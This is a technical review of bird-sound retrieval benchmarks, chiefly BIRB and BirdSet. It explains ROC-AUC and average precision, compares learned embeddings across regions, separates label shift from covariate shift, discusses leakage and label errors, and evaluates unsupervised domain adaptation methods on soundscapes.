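ROC-AUC is the probability that a random window with the species (a positive) ranks above a random window without it (a negative). With D⁺ for the set of positives and D⁻ for the set of negatives, the standard formula is

ROC-AUC = (1 / (|D⁺| |D⁻|)) Σ Σ [s(x⁺) > s(x⁻)]

The sums run over every pair of one positive and one negative, and the bracket equals 1 if the positive has the higher similarity and 0 otherwise. Hamer and colleagues print the inequality in reverse, which would give a perfect ranking a score of 0. Their results clearly follow the standard form, which *Birds, bats and beyond* prints.

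Average precision, or AP, looks at each positive in turn and asks what share of the list down to that point is positive:

AP = (1 / |D⁺|) Σ (positives ranked at or above x⁺) / (all windows ranked at or above x⁺)

Suppose a list has six windows and the true calls are at ranks 1 and 3. There are two positives and four negatives, and so eight pairs. The call at rank 1 beats all four negatives and the call at rank 3 beats three, so ROC-AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. For AP, the share of positives is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/3 at rank 3, and the average of the two is 0.833. Other rankings of the same six windows can separate the measures much further:

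| Ranks of the two true calls | ROC-AUC | AP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.875 | 0.833 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.750 | 0.583 |

AP is higher for the second ranking than for the third because the second has a true call at the top. ROC-AUC, which weights every wrongly ordered pair equally, is higher for the third. *Birds, bats and beyond* has an example with the same two pairs of scores.

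The measures also differ in the expected score of a random ranking. For ROC-AUC, it is 0.5 however rare the species is. For AP, when there is only one true call, it is about 0.29 with ten windows but less than 0.01 with 1,000. Hamer and colleagues chose ROC-AUC so that they could compare species with very different numbers of calls, though researchers dispute which measure is better.

One minus ROC-AUC is the average share of negatives that rank above a true call. At a ROC-AUC of 0.75, a true call ranks below a quarter of the windows without the bird, on average. Some true calls may still be at the top of the list, but ROC-AUC alone doesn't show whether they are.

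### Averaging over species

BIRB calculates ROC-AUC for each species and then averages over species, because pooling all the calls would let common species dominate. In an example from *Birds, bats and beyond*, a model has a precision of 5/5 on a common species and 0/1 on a rare one. The pooled precision is 5/6, but the average over the two species is 1/2.

For the average, Hamer and colleagues use the geometric mean. With S species and scores a₁ to a_S, it is

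cROC-AUC = (a₁ × a₂ × … × a_S)^(1/S)

If a model scores 0.8 on one species and 0.5 on another, the ordinary average is 0.65 and the geometric mean is 0.632, the square root of 0.40. Improving either score by 0.1 would raise the ordinary average to 0.70, but the geometric mean would rise to 0.693 if the weaker score improved and only to 0.671 if the stronger one did. The geometric mean therefore gives more credit for improvement on the species where a model scores lowest, and it lowers the score of a model that does very well on some species and badly on others.

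Other bird-sound benchmarks report two averages of AP. Class mean average precision, or cmAP, is the unweighted average of the AP for each species. For sample-wise mean average precision, species are ranked within each clip, and the resulting AP is averaged over clips. If a clip contains two species, and a model ranks them first and third out of six possible species, the AP for that clip is again 0.833. A model can have a high sample-wise score despite poor results on rare species, because few clips contain them.

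### What the baseline compares

Hamer and colleagues ran the same search with seven kinds of embedding. The simplest involves no learning. A program shrinks the mel spectrogram by averaging neighbouring values, then writes the result as one list of numbers. These pooled spectrograms are the baseline that a trained network must do better than to be useful here. Hamer and colleagues also tried other handcrafted features, including the statistics from BEANS, a benchmark covering many kinds of animal.

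Hamer and colleagues trained small and large versions of two networks, EfficientNet and Conformer, on BIRB's Xeno-Canto data for a million steps. EfficientNet is a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, which scans the spectrogram for local patterns. Conformer comes from speech recognition and adds attention, a mechanism that relates sounds at different moments in a clip. All four networks learned to predict separately whether each species was present, which suits clips with several birds. The team used the Pennsylvania soundscapes to choose settings, including whether to train the network to predict broader groups in the bird family tree as well.

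The last two networks were trained on AudioSet, a standard collection of general audio comparable in size to Xeno-Canto. YAMNet is a convolutional network that classifies sound events. AudioMAE is a transformer with 300 million parameters that learned without labels by filling in hidden parts of spectrograms. Hamer and colleagues used a re-implementation of AudioMAE. After further training with labels, it scored 46.4 on AudioSet, close to the 47.3 reported for the original, so errors in the re-implementation are unlikely to explain its results on birds.

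### Results with 16 exemplars

The table gives the geometric-mean ROC-AUC for each region. Where there are two numbers, the first is for focal candidates and the second for soundscapes.

| Embedding | New York | Colombia and Costa Rica | Hawai'i | Peru (soundscapes only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled spectrograms | 0.62 / 0.51 | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.60 / 0.47 | 0.46 |
| EfficientNet, small | 0.84 / 0.73 | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0.91 / 0.73 | 0.62 |
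| EfficientNet, large | 0.81 / 0.71 | 0.86 / 0.79 | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Conformer, small | 0.87 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.93 / 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Conformer, large | 0.84 / 0.71 | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.91 / 0.73 | 0.56 |
| YAMNet | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.62 / 0.51 | 0.65 / 0.50 | 0.49 |
| AudioMAE | 0.53 / 0.49 | 0.56 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.49 | 0.48 |

Every embedding did worse on soundscapes than on focal recordings. For the small Conformer, the share of negatives that rank above a true call rose from roughly 13% to 25% in New York and from 7% to 23% in Hawai'i. The small Conformer was usually the best model. The small EfficientNet did slightly better on the soundscapes from Colombia and Costa Rica, though the two tied there when the candidates were focal recordings.

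No model scored above 0.65 in Peru. The 21 hours of Peruvian audio give about 30,000 windows. At 0.65, roughly a third of the windows without a given species, or around 10,000, would rank above the average window that contains it. Overlapping song in the dawn chorus may partly explain the low scores.

Hamer and colleagues also searched Xeno-Canto recordings whose contributors had listed the species only as a background bird. For New York's species, finding calls in these recordings appeared harder than in focal recordings or soundscapes. But lists of background birds are unreliable, so wrong labels could explain part of the difference.

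Adding exemplars improved retrieval, but the gains were small after eight. In New York, the small Conformer's score on soundscapes rose from 0.65 with one exemplar to 0.74 with eight and 0.75 with 16. On focal candidates, it rose from 0.76 to 0.86 and then 0.87. A single clip may contain an unusual call or another bird. Averaging several clips reduces the effect of these, and with eight clips most of the effect is already gone, so adding more helps little.

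But averaging can't remove a difference that all the exemplars share. Sixteen focal clips give a better estimate of how a species sounds close to a microphone, but that estimate may still poorly match the same bird 50 metres away in the rain. The results fit this explanation, since the small Conformer's gap between focal recordings and soundscapes was nearly the same with 16 exemplars as with one in all three regions with focal candidates. *Mind the Domain Gap* (2024), which uses prototypical networks to detect animal sounds, likewise notes that these networks do worse when the test recordings differ drastically from the training ones.

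### Bird training carries over to unseen species

The networks trained on birds could find the withheld species of Hawai'i, and of Colombia and Costa Rica, from a few examples. The small Conformer scored 0.77 and 0.79 on the soundscapes. A network has to represent details of pitch, rhythm and tone to tell thousands of species apart, and many of these details apparently distinguish new species too.

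YAMNet and AudioMAE scored between 0.45 and 0.51 on the soundscapes of the three main regions, which is close to chance. They were little better than the pooled spectrograms and sometimes worse. Training on general audio helps a network distinguish birdsong from speech or engines, but does little to help it distinguish one warbler from another. Extra training on AudioSet's labels, which cover general sounds, did not consistently improve AudioMAE.

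In the two Sierra Nevada sets, YAMNet and AudioMAE scored below chance, between 0.41 and 0.45. Scores this low suggest that the embeddings contain information about something other than species. For example, if similarity depends mostly on loudness or background noise, a clear focal exemplar would match the windows in which another bird is close to the microphone. Nobody has tested this explanation on BIRB.

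Surprisingly, the withheld species were no harder to find than New York's rare ones, each of which had ten recordings in the training data. The small Conformer scored higher in both withheld regions than in New York, on focal candidates and on soundscapes. Hamer and colleagues suggest that ten recordings may be too few to help among so many other species, or that the New York data may simply be difficult.

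Recordings shared between the exemplars and the candidates may also contribute to the difference on focal candidates. For withheld species, both come from the same pool of Xeno-Canto recordings, and Hamer and colleagues describe no step that removes an exemplar's own recording from the candidates. Windows from that recording would be easy to find because they would have the same microphone and background as the exemplar, and probably the same individual bird. For New York, the exemplars and focal candidates come from separate recordings. Shared recordings can't explain the results on soundscapes, where no candidate comes from Xeno-Canto.

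A better test keeps the evaluation recordings the same and changes only the training data. Hamer and colleagues trained another small EfficientNet on the whole of Xeno-Canto, including the withheld species and all the recordings of the rare ones. The results improved surprisingly little, in their view. For New York's species, the two networks performed almost identically on focal, background and soundscape recordings. With this baseline, training without labels for the target species seems to reduce performance only slightly.

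That conclusion may not hold for other ways of using the same network. Training on extra recordings of a species adjusts the network's last layer to recognise it. The baseline discards that layer, so the extra recordings help the baseline only if they also improve the embedding.

Results from the remaining regions are mixed. The training data included every species in the High Sierra set, yet the small Conformer scored 0.76 there, about the same as for the withheld birds of Hawai'i. In the other Sierra Nevada set, all the models did worse on species they had trained on than on withheld ones, while in Peru they did better. Hamer and colleagues could not explain either result. Scores also varied more for withheld species, and the type of call may matter as much as whether a network has trained on it. A loud, distinctive whistle is easy to match from one example, but a thin note that several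 species share is hard to match however many examples are available.

### Larger networks did not help

On soundscapes with 16 exemplars, a large network did better than its smaller version in only one of 12 comparisons (two for each of the six test regions). That was EfficientNet in Peru, and one other comparison was a tie. In DomainBed, by contrast, a larger network had clearly helped.

The large networks also did worse on focal candidates in all three regions, so the problem isn't specific to soundscapes. The larger networks seem to have produced less useful embeddings. Hamer and colleagues suspect that the training data are the cause, but they present this as an intuition that needs further study. Xeno-Canto is large overall, but many of its species have few recordings, and a large network can memorise a handful of clips without learning what they have in common. The experiment compared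 only two sizes of two designs, with one dataset, so it's weak evidence about larger bird-sound models in general.

### Learned class weights and exemplar averages

For New York's rare birds, Hamer and colleagues could replace the average of the exemplars with something the network had learned. The last layer of a classifier stores one list of numbers, or weight vector, for each species. The network's score for species c is

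score(c, x) = w_c · f(x) + b_c

where w_c is the weight vector and b_c is a constant. Since w_c has the same length as an embedding, it can serve as the query in a cosine search. For all the bird-trained networks, this worked better than averaging exemplars.

Both queries use the same ten recordings of the species, so the weight vector's advantage probably comes from what the network learned about other birds. Training adjusts the weight vector to separate the species from all the others, while an average also includes the sounds the species shares with them.

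Suppose the first number in an embedding measures something that all songbirds share and the second separates species A from species B. The average of A's exemplars is (10, 2), a new call from A is (6, 4), and a call from B is (10, −1). The cosine similarity to the average is 0.92 for A's call and 0.96 for B's, so a search for A ranks B's call first. A weight vector of (0, 1) ignores the shared feature. The cosine similarity to this vector is 0.55 for A's call and −0.10 for B's, so A's call now ranks first.

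An ecologist can't use this method for a withheld species, because the network has no weight vector for it. But the result suggests that the search could make better use of the exemplars if it also used examples without the target sound. *Learning to detect an animal sound from five examples* does this by calculating a second average from such examples. The system counts a new clip as a detection if its embedding is closer to the exemplars' average than to this second average.

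### What a plain average leaves out

Averaging can also fail when a species has more than one type of call. If a bird's song has the embedding (10, 0) and its alarm call has (0, 10), the average of one exemplar of each is (5, 5). A true song has a similarity of only 0.71 to this average, while a call from an unrelated species at (7, 7) scores 1. Ranking candidates by their best match to any single exemplar would put the true song first. A nearest-neighbour classifier also compares a clip with individual examples, and *Clustering and novel class recognition* (2025) used one, along with clustering, to compare the embeddings of 15 bioacoustic models. However, when exemplars are used individually, one mislabelled clip can bring in many false matches, whereas averaging dilutes its effect.

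Another option is to freeze the network and train a small classifier on the exemplars. *Birds, bats and beyond* describes work by Ghani and colleagues, who trained linear classifiers on embeddings from bird networks and got good results with as few as four examples per class. Their tasks included bird call types, frogs, bats and marine mammals. These results are encouraging for rare calls, but they aren't directly comparable with BIRB's baseline because Ghani and colleagues classified clips rather than searching soundscapes.

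BIRB's recordings are also used in classification tests. *Torus embeddings* (2026) trains on 684,000 items from BIRB and uses six test sets of 7,000 to 60,000 items. A model gets one or five labelled examples of each species and has to name the species in new clips. The score is accuracy, averaged over ten random draws. It depends on the number of species to choose from, since random guessing gives 20% accuracy with five species but only 1% with 100. *Domain-Invariant Representation Learning of Bird Sounds* (2024) criticises earlier tests with five species and one example of each as unrealistic, and instead uses soundscapes with varying numbers of species. Neither paper's accuracy scores are comparable with BIRB's ROC-AUC.

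Hamer and colleagues describe the baseline as intentionally simple and say that the scores for YAMNet and AudioMAE do not show the best that either network could achieve. Fine-tuning either one on Xeno-Canto might greatly improve its embeddings. How features are read out from a frozen network may matter too. *Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?* (2025) tests a model of AudioMAE's type trained on bird recordings, and reads out its frozen features with a trained set of prototypes instead of a plain average.

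The bird-trained networks might also improve if they could adapt to the exemplars or to unlabelled audio from the forest. The baseline allows neither. Its score of 0.61 for the small Conformer in Peru shows how well a fixed embedding and a plain average work there, but does not show how much of the remaining error better methods could remove.

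## Which shift causes the loss, and how far the scores can be trusted

BIRB's soundscapes differ from the Xeno-Canto archive in both recording conditions and species mix. A developer who wants to raise the soundscape scores needs to know which difference lowers them more. Hamer and colleagues ran an extra experiment to try to separate the two effects.

### Separating the species mix from the recording conditions

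They split Xeno-Canto into training data and held-out data, trained each of their four bird networks, and compared its scores on four collections:

1. A small sample of the training data
2. Held-out Xeno-Canto clips with the same species mix as the training data
3. Held-out Xeno-Canto clips with the species mix of the Pennsylvania soundscapes
4. The Pennsylvania soundscapes themselves

Every Pennsylvania species also occurs in the archive, so the test involves no novel classes. A drop in score from collection 1 to collection 2 is ordinary overfitting. Only the species mix changes between collections 2 and 3, so Hamer and colleagues attribute that drop to label shift. They attribute the drop from collection 3 to collection 4 to covariate shift, because the recordings change while the species mix stays the same.

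The covariate-shift gap was larger than the label-shift gap. The networks also overfitted noticeably, and the amount varied considerably between species. Class imbalance may explain this, since a network can memorise the few clips it has of a rare bird.

The label-shift gap was small even though the two species mixes differ. *Birds, bats and beyond* compares how common each species is in Xeno-Canto and in seven soundscape sets. The correlations run from −0.16 to 0.10, and none differs significantly from zero. The correlation for Pennsylvania is apparently −0.01, although the table lists the citation for the Pennsylvania recordings under the name New York.

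Results for single species varied much more than the averages suggest:

| Species | Main cause of the loss, according to the paper's main text | According to its appendix |
|---|---|---|
| American Goldfinch | Covariate shift | Covariate shift, with little effect from label shift |
| Chestnut-sided Warbler | No loss | No notable loss |
| Black-capped Chickadee | Ordinary overfitting | The change of species mix, and covariate shift |
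| Black-and-white Warbler | Not discussed | Label shift, with a further loss from covariate shift |
| Scarlet Tanager | Label shift | Both shifts |

The two accounts disagree about the chickadee and the tanager, probably because both rely on reading curves by eye. The species curves also use a logit scale, which stretches differences near 1, so a fall from 0.98 to 0.96 looks as large as a fall from 0.67 to 0.50. The table is good evidence that species differ, but weaker evidence about which shift causes the loss for any one species.

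### Why ROC-AUC shows little of the label shift

A species' ROC-AUC compares clips that contain it with clips that don't, so it doesn't depend on how common the species is. A new species mix can change the score only by changing which other birds supply the negatives. If each clip contains one species, the score for species c is

ROC-AUC(c) = Σ wⱼ A(c, j)

where wⱼ is the share of the negatives that come from species j, and A(c, j) is the probability that a clip of c ranks above a clip of j in a search for c. Resampling Xeno-Canto changes the weights wⱼ and leaves every A(c, j) alone.

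Suppose species A sounds like species B and unlike every other bird. B supplies 1% of the negatives in the archive and 40% in Pennsylvania. In focal recordings, a clip of A beats a clip of B 95% of the time and a clip of any other bird 99% of the time. In soundscapes, the figures are 70% and 90%. The ROC-AUC for A is then:

| | Archive's species mix | Pennsylvania's species mix |
|---|---|---|
| Focal recordings | 0.990 | 0.974 |
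| Soundscapes | 0.898 | 0.820 |

Hamer and colleagues changed the species mix first and the recordings second. In the example, that order gives a loss of 0.016 from label shift and 0.154 from covariate shift. Changing the recordings first gives 0.078 from label shift and 0.092 from covariate shift. Label shift accounts for 9% of the same total loss in one order and 46% in the other. Label shift causes a larger loss in soundscapes because noise makes A and B harder to tell apart, and neither order is more correct. Someone could partly check the reverse order by resampling the Pennsylvania windows, but these contain only 48 species, so they can't reproduce the archive's mix.

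The new mix of species can also raise a score. If species B doesn't live in Pennsylvania, species A becomes easier to find there. A small average gap may therefore hide large gains for some species and large losses for others. The average may also cover different species before and after the change, since the archive has thousands that Pennsylvania lacks. The curves for single species avoid that problem.

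ROC-AUC misses some of the harm from label shift. In an earlier example, a chirp had an 80% probability of coming from species A in training, but only 31% in a forest where A was rare. A program that has to name the bird will get many such clips wrong. But a search for A ranks clips only by their score for A, and lowering all those scores by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, so ROC-AUC stays the same.

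Precision, by contrast, depends on how common a species is, as in the earlier example with foxes. Pennsylvania's mix has only 48 species, against thousands in the archive, so most of the 48 make up a larger share of the clips in Pennsylvania's mix than in the archive's. Many of them could therefore have had a higher average precision there. So the finding that covariate shift matters more is partly a result of using ROC-AUC.

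### What the covariate-shift gap includes

The resampled clips differ from the Pennsylvania soundscapes in which species sing together, as well as in microphones and background noise. In *BirdSet*, Rauch, Schwinger and colleagues (2024) cut the same soundscapes into 4,560 five-second segments. The recordings have 16,052 labels, or about 3.5 per segment, though some labels mark repeated calls by one bird. A focal clip usually has one labelled species, so resampling can reproduce how often each species occurs in Pennsylvania, but not which species occur together. If the label of a window is the set of all species in it, a change in these combinations is a label shift, but it counts as covariate shift in the experiment.

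Overlapping song can't explain all the difficulty, however. Boudiaf and colleagues made a version of their soundscape test that excluded clips with more than one bird annotation. Their unadapted network still identified the bird correctly in only 51% of the Pennsylvania clips and 15% to 34% of those from the other five test regions. This test has no focal score for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the BIRB gap remains without overlap.

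Label quality affects the gap too, and probably makes it look smaller than it is. Some focal clips don't contain the species in their label. If a share ε of the supposed positives are wrong in this way, and rank no better than random clips, a true ROC-AUC of a becomes

measured ROC-AUC = (1 − ε)a + 0.5ε

If 10% of the labels for the focal recordings are wrong, a true score of 0.98 on them is measured as 0.93. With a soundscape score of 0.82, the measured gap is then 0.11 instead of the true 0.16. Experts labelled the soundscapes more reliably, so label errors lower that score less.

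Hamer and colleagues used Pennsylvania to choose the networks' settings, so the networks may do slightly better there than in a region they didn't use for this. The experiment also changes only the test recordings and keeps the training data fixed, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from unfamiliar sounds and how much from sounds that are hard to identify. Separating the two would require training a second network partly on labelled soundscapes. The six hours from Pennsylvania would probably be too little, but New York has 285 hours.

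### Models that have trained on the test recordings

A model may also score well because its training data included the test recordings. Boudiaf and colleagues describe BirdNET as the most comprehensive bird classifier they knew of, but they left it out of their study because of what its developers told them. The public versions had been trained on soundscapes as well as focal recordings, including many of the datasets they planned to test on. They trained their own network on Xeno-Canto instead. Rauch and colleagues also left BirdNET out of *BirdSet* because of possible leakage. Their decision was probably well informed, since Stefan Kahl, who led the 2021 paper on BirdNET, is a co-author of *BirdSet*.

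If a network has trained on an hour of forest audio with the experts' labels, testing it on the same hour measures how well it has memorised the site, its background noise and perhaps individual birds. The gap between its scores on focal and soundscape recordings would be small, and a reader could mistake this for robustness.

Leaving a model out keeps the comparison fair but doesn't help an ecologist considering that model. An informative test of BirdNET would need soundscapes from outside its training data, ideally ones recorded after the developers collected that data. Developers of newer models could make such tests easier by publishing a list of the recordings they trained on.

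A milder form of leakage affects BIRB's withheld species. The full Xeno-Canto archive includes labelled recordings of the Hawaiian birds, so they aren't new to any model trained on all of it. This probably matters more for a model that uses its own classification layer than for the simple search, where training on the whole archive barely changed the results.

### Missing and misplaced labels

Labels also limit how far a score can be trusted, especially when volunteers haven't listed every bird in the background. Hamer and colleagues exclude clips with listed background birds from the focal candidates, but clips with unlisted ones remain, and a model that correctly detects an unlisted bird loses points.

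How many points a perfect model loses to missing labels depends on the measure. Suppose 10,000 windows contain 20 calls of a species, but annotators labelled only ten of them. A perfect model ranks all 20 first, in no particular order. Its ROC-AUC is still about 0.9995, because the ten unlabelled calls are a tiny share of the windows counted as negatives. But its average precision drops to about 0.57, because half of the top 20 results count as mistakes.

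An expert could listen to the highest-ranked detections that were scored as mistakes and correct the labels. Checking only one model's detections would favour that model, because real calls found only by other models would still count as errors. Pooling the top results of several models before the expert listens is fairer.

Cutting soundscapes into windows creates another kind of label error. *Birds, bats and beyond* warns that if a window is given the label of any annotated call that overlaps it, the label may be based on only a tiny fragment of sound. For calls that cross a boundary, Rauch and colleagues reduce the problem by labelling a window only if it contains more than half a second of the call.

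Scores for species with only a few calls are noisy even when every label is right. Boudiaf and colleagues exclude species with fewer than five vocalisations in a dataset when they calculate class mean average precision (cmAP). This makes the average steadier but leaves out the birds that are hardest to find. A benchmark for conservation could report these species separately, with the number of calls each score is based on.

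### One region for tuning

Hamer and colleagues considered five learning rates and three on-off choices, up to 40 combinations, and picked the one with the highest ROC-AUC in Pennsylvania. Rauch and colleagues also used Pennsylvania to choose which version of a network to test. Both teams met the main requirement, which is to make the choice without using the test regions, but results in a single region can be a poor guide to results in the others.

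An adaptation method that helps in the region used to tune it can do harm elsewhere, and a developer who tests only in that region won't see the harm. Boudiaf and colleagues tuned adaptation methods on the High Sierra recordings, with roughly 200 experiments per method. One was pseudo-labelling, which trains a model on its own confident predictions for unlabelled audio as if they were correct. With the chosen settings, it raised sample-wise mean average precision by 8.2 points in the High Sierra but lowered it by nearly 24 points in Hawai'i.

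Networks that don't adapt to the test audio may be less sensitive to the choice of region, since a bad setting can't make them progressively worse after deployment. It would still be better to tune on each region in turn, test on the others and report the spread. This resembles the leave-one-group-out rule in DomainBed and takes several times as much computing. *Birds, bats and beyond* supports testing on many regions and tasks because results depend on which training and test conditions a researcher pairs.

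### ROC-AUC or average precision

Researchers disagree about how to score a ranking even when the labels are perfect. Hamer and colleagues chose ROC-AUC for BIRB, while the BirdCLEF competitions have generally used cmAP. *Birds, bats and beyond* also favours ROC-AUC on most points, but all five of its authors worked on BIRB, so it isn't an independent opinion.

The average precision expected from random guessing falls as calls become rarer, while the expected ROC-AUC stays the same. A difference in average precision between two regions may therefore reflect only how often the birds call.

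Averaging over species can make this worse. *Birds, bats and beyond* gives an example in which a model improves slightly on a rare class but can no longer recognise a common one. ROC-AUC falls, as it should, but mean average precision rises, because a class present in, say, 90% of the examples scores about 0.9 even by chance, so losing it barely lowers the mean. The example is extreme for bird sound, since few species call in 90% of windows, but smaller distortions of the same kind seem likely.

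Average precision is also sensitive to small changes at the top of the list. If a species has one true call, moving it from first to second place halves the score. Hamer and colleagues add that bpref, a measure closely related to ROC-AUC, agreed better with human judgements of search results, particularly when few examples had labels.

Average precision can show much better than ROC-AUC how useful a ranked list is to an ecologist searching for a bird's calls. At BIRB's spacing, about 70 hours of audio gives 100,000 five-second windows. If nearly all of them are negatives and the ROC-AUC is 0.95, around 5,000 windows without the bird rank above a true call on average, and listening to them would take almost seven hours. If the species has a single call, at rank 5,001, average precision is 0.0002.

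ROC-AUC also barely differs between a good list and an excellent one. Moving the only true call from rank 100 to rank 2 among 100,000 windows raises ROC-AUC from 0.999 to 0.99999, and average precision from 0.01 to 0.5. The ecologist then has to listen to two windows instead of 100 to find the call. Average precision's sensitivity, which *Birds, bats and beyond* treats as a weakness, is useful to someone who will listen only to the top of the list.

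Specifying what is being compared resolves much of the disagreement. The chance level matters for comparing regions or species, which is a large part of BIRB's purpose, but much less for comparing two models on the same windows, because the chance level for each species is then the same for both models.

*Birds, bats and beyond* acknowledges that BIRB's version of ROC-AUC still depends on the species mix, because the negatives for each species are all the others. Comparing each pair of species separately would remove this dependence, but it is hard to apply to soundscapes because windows without any birds aren't like an ordinary class.

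Rauch and colleagues report both measures, and the two sometimes favour different models. They trained a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, on Xeno-Canto and compared it with Perch, Google's bird-sound classifier:

| Soundscapes | cmAP, ConvNeXt | cmAP, Perch | ROC-AUC, ConvNeXt | ROC-AUC, Perch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania (used for tuning) | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Hawai'i | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
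| Peru | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Average of seven test sets | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

In Pennsylvania, ConvNeXt has the higher cmAP and Perch the higher ROC-AUC. In Hawai'i both rankings are reversed, though the difference in cmAP is tiny. On average the models are nearly level on both measures. But DBD-research-group's *BirdSet Leaderboard* also gives top-1 accuracy, the share of segments in which the model's highest-scoring species is present, and there Perch leads by 0.61 to 0.51. Perch is therefore the better choice for an ecologist who wants one reliable species name per segment, even though it is slightly behind on ROC-AUC.

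Ghani (2026), in *Twelve quick tips*, recommends evaluating models by the real-world consequences of their errors. In a search for an endangered bird, missing the only call may be much worse than an extra hour of listening. In a survey of common species, missed calls may be less of a problem than a long list of false detections. In either case, it would be useful to report, alongside the averages, the number of true calls among as many windows as the ecologist has time to hear.

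These measures, when averaged over a whole region, don't show whether a model's errors depend on the site. Ecologists often use detections to study how birds respond to elevation, season or human activity. Suppose a noisy stream makes a model miss half the calls in a gully but few on the ridge above. An ecologist could then conclude from the detections that the birds prefer the ridge, even if equal numbers live in both places. To catch this error, the ecologist needs labelled windows from both sites and a separate score for each.

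## Adapting a model to new recordings without labels

BIRB's baseline uses the same frozen network in every forest, though adjusting it on audio from each forest might help. *Perch 2.0*, a 2025 paper on Google's bird-sound model, reports that users of such models often have few or no labels but may have plenty of unlabelled data. Source-free domain adaptation uses unlabelled recordings from the new site to adjust a trained network. It does not need the original training data, which may be too large to process again or unavailable to the ecologist.

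Researchers had compared most of these methods on images. In 2023, Boudiaf and colleagues applied them to birdsong to find out whether they would work there too.

### How the methods adjust a network

AdaBN changes none of the learned weights. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature with figures recorded during training:

normalised value = (value − training mean) / training standard deviation

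AdaBN runs the new clips through the network, remeasures the mean and standard deviation, and replaces the old values. This applies the realignment from the earlier two-class example to every batch normalisation layer.

TENT also updates these figures, and then makes the predictions more confident. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction with probability p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

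The entropy of a yes-or-no prediction with probability p is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. TENT adjusts the scale and offset of each normalisation layer to reduce the entropy on the new clips. It relies on clips of the same class forming a cluster, so that a good boundary between classes passes through the empty space between clusters and few clips have uncertain predictions.

Pseudo-labelling, mentioned earlier, has four steps:

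1. The network predicts labels for the new clips.
2. A program keeps the predictions above a confidence threshold.
3. Training continues as if these predictions were correct.
4. The updated network makes new predictions, and the cycle repeats.

Correct predictions can help the network learn how familiar species sound at the new site, but wrong ones reinforce its errors. DUST and SHOT are two variants designed to improve the pseudo-labels. DUST makes several predictions for each clip with random parts of the network switched off, and uses only the clips for which those predictions agree. SHOT gives each clip the label of the class whose average embedding is nearest, and adjusts the whole network except the final classification layer.

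Dropout Student adds noise to the training. The complete network (the "teacher") produces a pseudo-label, and the same network with random parts switched off (the "student") is trained to reproduce it. This is harder than repeating a prediction because the student has incomplete information. Another method, NRC, trains the network to give similar predictions to clips with similar embeddings.

### One region for tuning and six for testing

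Boudiaf and colleagues trained an EfficientNet on Xeno-Canto recordings of 10,932 species and adapted it separately to each of six test regions. They adapted the model on three quarters of a region's clips, without labels, and tested it on the rest. Pennsylvania, New York, Hawai'i and the Sierra Nevada also appear in BIRB. The other two test sets are small, with six hours of recordings from Caples Creek in California and eight from Colombia.

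Boudiaf and colleagues chose the settings for each method on recordings from the High Sierra, then used them in all six test regions. They tuned each method with roughly 200 runs, varying the learning rate, whether to adjust every weight or only the normalisation layers, and settings specific to the method. The test scores are averages over five runs.

The experiment did use the experts' labels to select clips for adaptation. The program dropped every five-second window that did not overlap an annotated call, so all the remaining clips contained at least one bird. In ordinary use, a method would also have to handle windows that contain only wind or insects.

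### Gains on corrupted photographs and losses on birdsong

The table compares sample-wise mAP on soundscapes with accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same 15 types of corruption as ImageNet-C to small photographs from ten classes.

| | CIFAR-10-C | High Sierra (tuning) | Pennsylvania | Hawai'i | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.7 | 63.8 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 53.0 |
| AdaBN | 80.1 | 53.0 | 38.8 | 30.7 | 49.3 |
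| TENT | 82.7 | 53.5 | 46.6 | 32.4 | 20.2 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 83.9 | 72.0 | 57.8 | 28.0 | 38.6 |
| SHOT | 82.6 | 67.5 | 53.7 | 57.7 | 43.9 |
| Dropout Student | 82.2 | 76.8 | 49.2 | 62.8 | 59.2 |

On the corrupted photographs of CIFAR-10-C, every method helps a lot, and the scores are within four points of each other. On the Hawai'i recordings, they range from 28.0 to 62.8. A developer who chose a method by its CIFAR-10-C score would pick pseudo-labelling, which did worst on the Hawai'i recordings.

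AdaBN and TENT lowered mAP in all seven regions. Boudiaf and colleagues found no settings that made either method useful, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the drop.

AdaBN alone gains 23 points on CIFAR-10-C, compared with TENT's 26, which suggests that most of TENT's gain there comes from updating the normalisation statistics. On the Hawaiian recordings, AdaBN alone lowers performance by 21 points. As in the realignment example, the cause may be a change in the mix of classes, since the Hawaiian set has only 27 of the 10,932 species in the training data. Boudiaf and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

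A shortage of training data may partly explain why pseudo-labelling raised the score by 8.2 points in the High Sierra but lowered it by 23.8 in Hawai'i. In Hawai'i, 44% of the species have fewer than 50 training examples, compared with 5% in the High Sierra, so Hawai'i's first pseudo-labels may have been worse. A low starting score can't fully explain the drop, because the network started slightly lower in Pennsylvania and still gained 6.9 points.

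Dropout Student did better overall, but its performance often improved, levelled off and then got worse as adaptation continued. Without labelled clips, a developer can't tell when to stop adapting to get the best performance.

### Why every probability can fall to zero

Boudiaf and colleagues suspect that TENT fails partly because several birds can sing in one clip. The network therefore makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each species, and all of these predictions can be no. The network was also much less confident on soundscapes than on focal recordings.

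A short calculation shows why this combination is dangerous. Write z for the network's raw score for one species, so that p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The entropy then changes with z at the rate

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

When p is below 0.5, z is negative and this rate is positive, so reducing the entropy means reducing z. Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 to three species, and the first is singing. TENT pushes all three probabilities towards zero, until the network predicts with minimal entropy that the clip contains no birds.

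An image classifier's probabilities usually have to add up to 1, so reducing their entropy can't make them all fall to zero. If they are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, it raises the 0.60.

The score for a clip depends only on how the model ranks the species, so lowering every probability evenly would leave mAP unchanged. The drop in mAP means that adaptation also changed the ranking.

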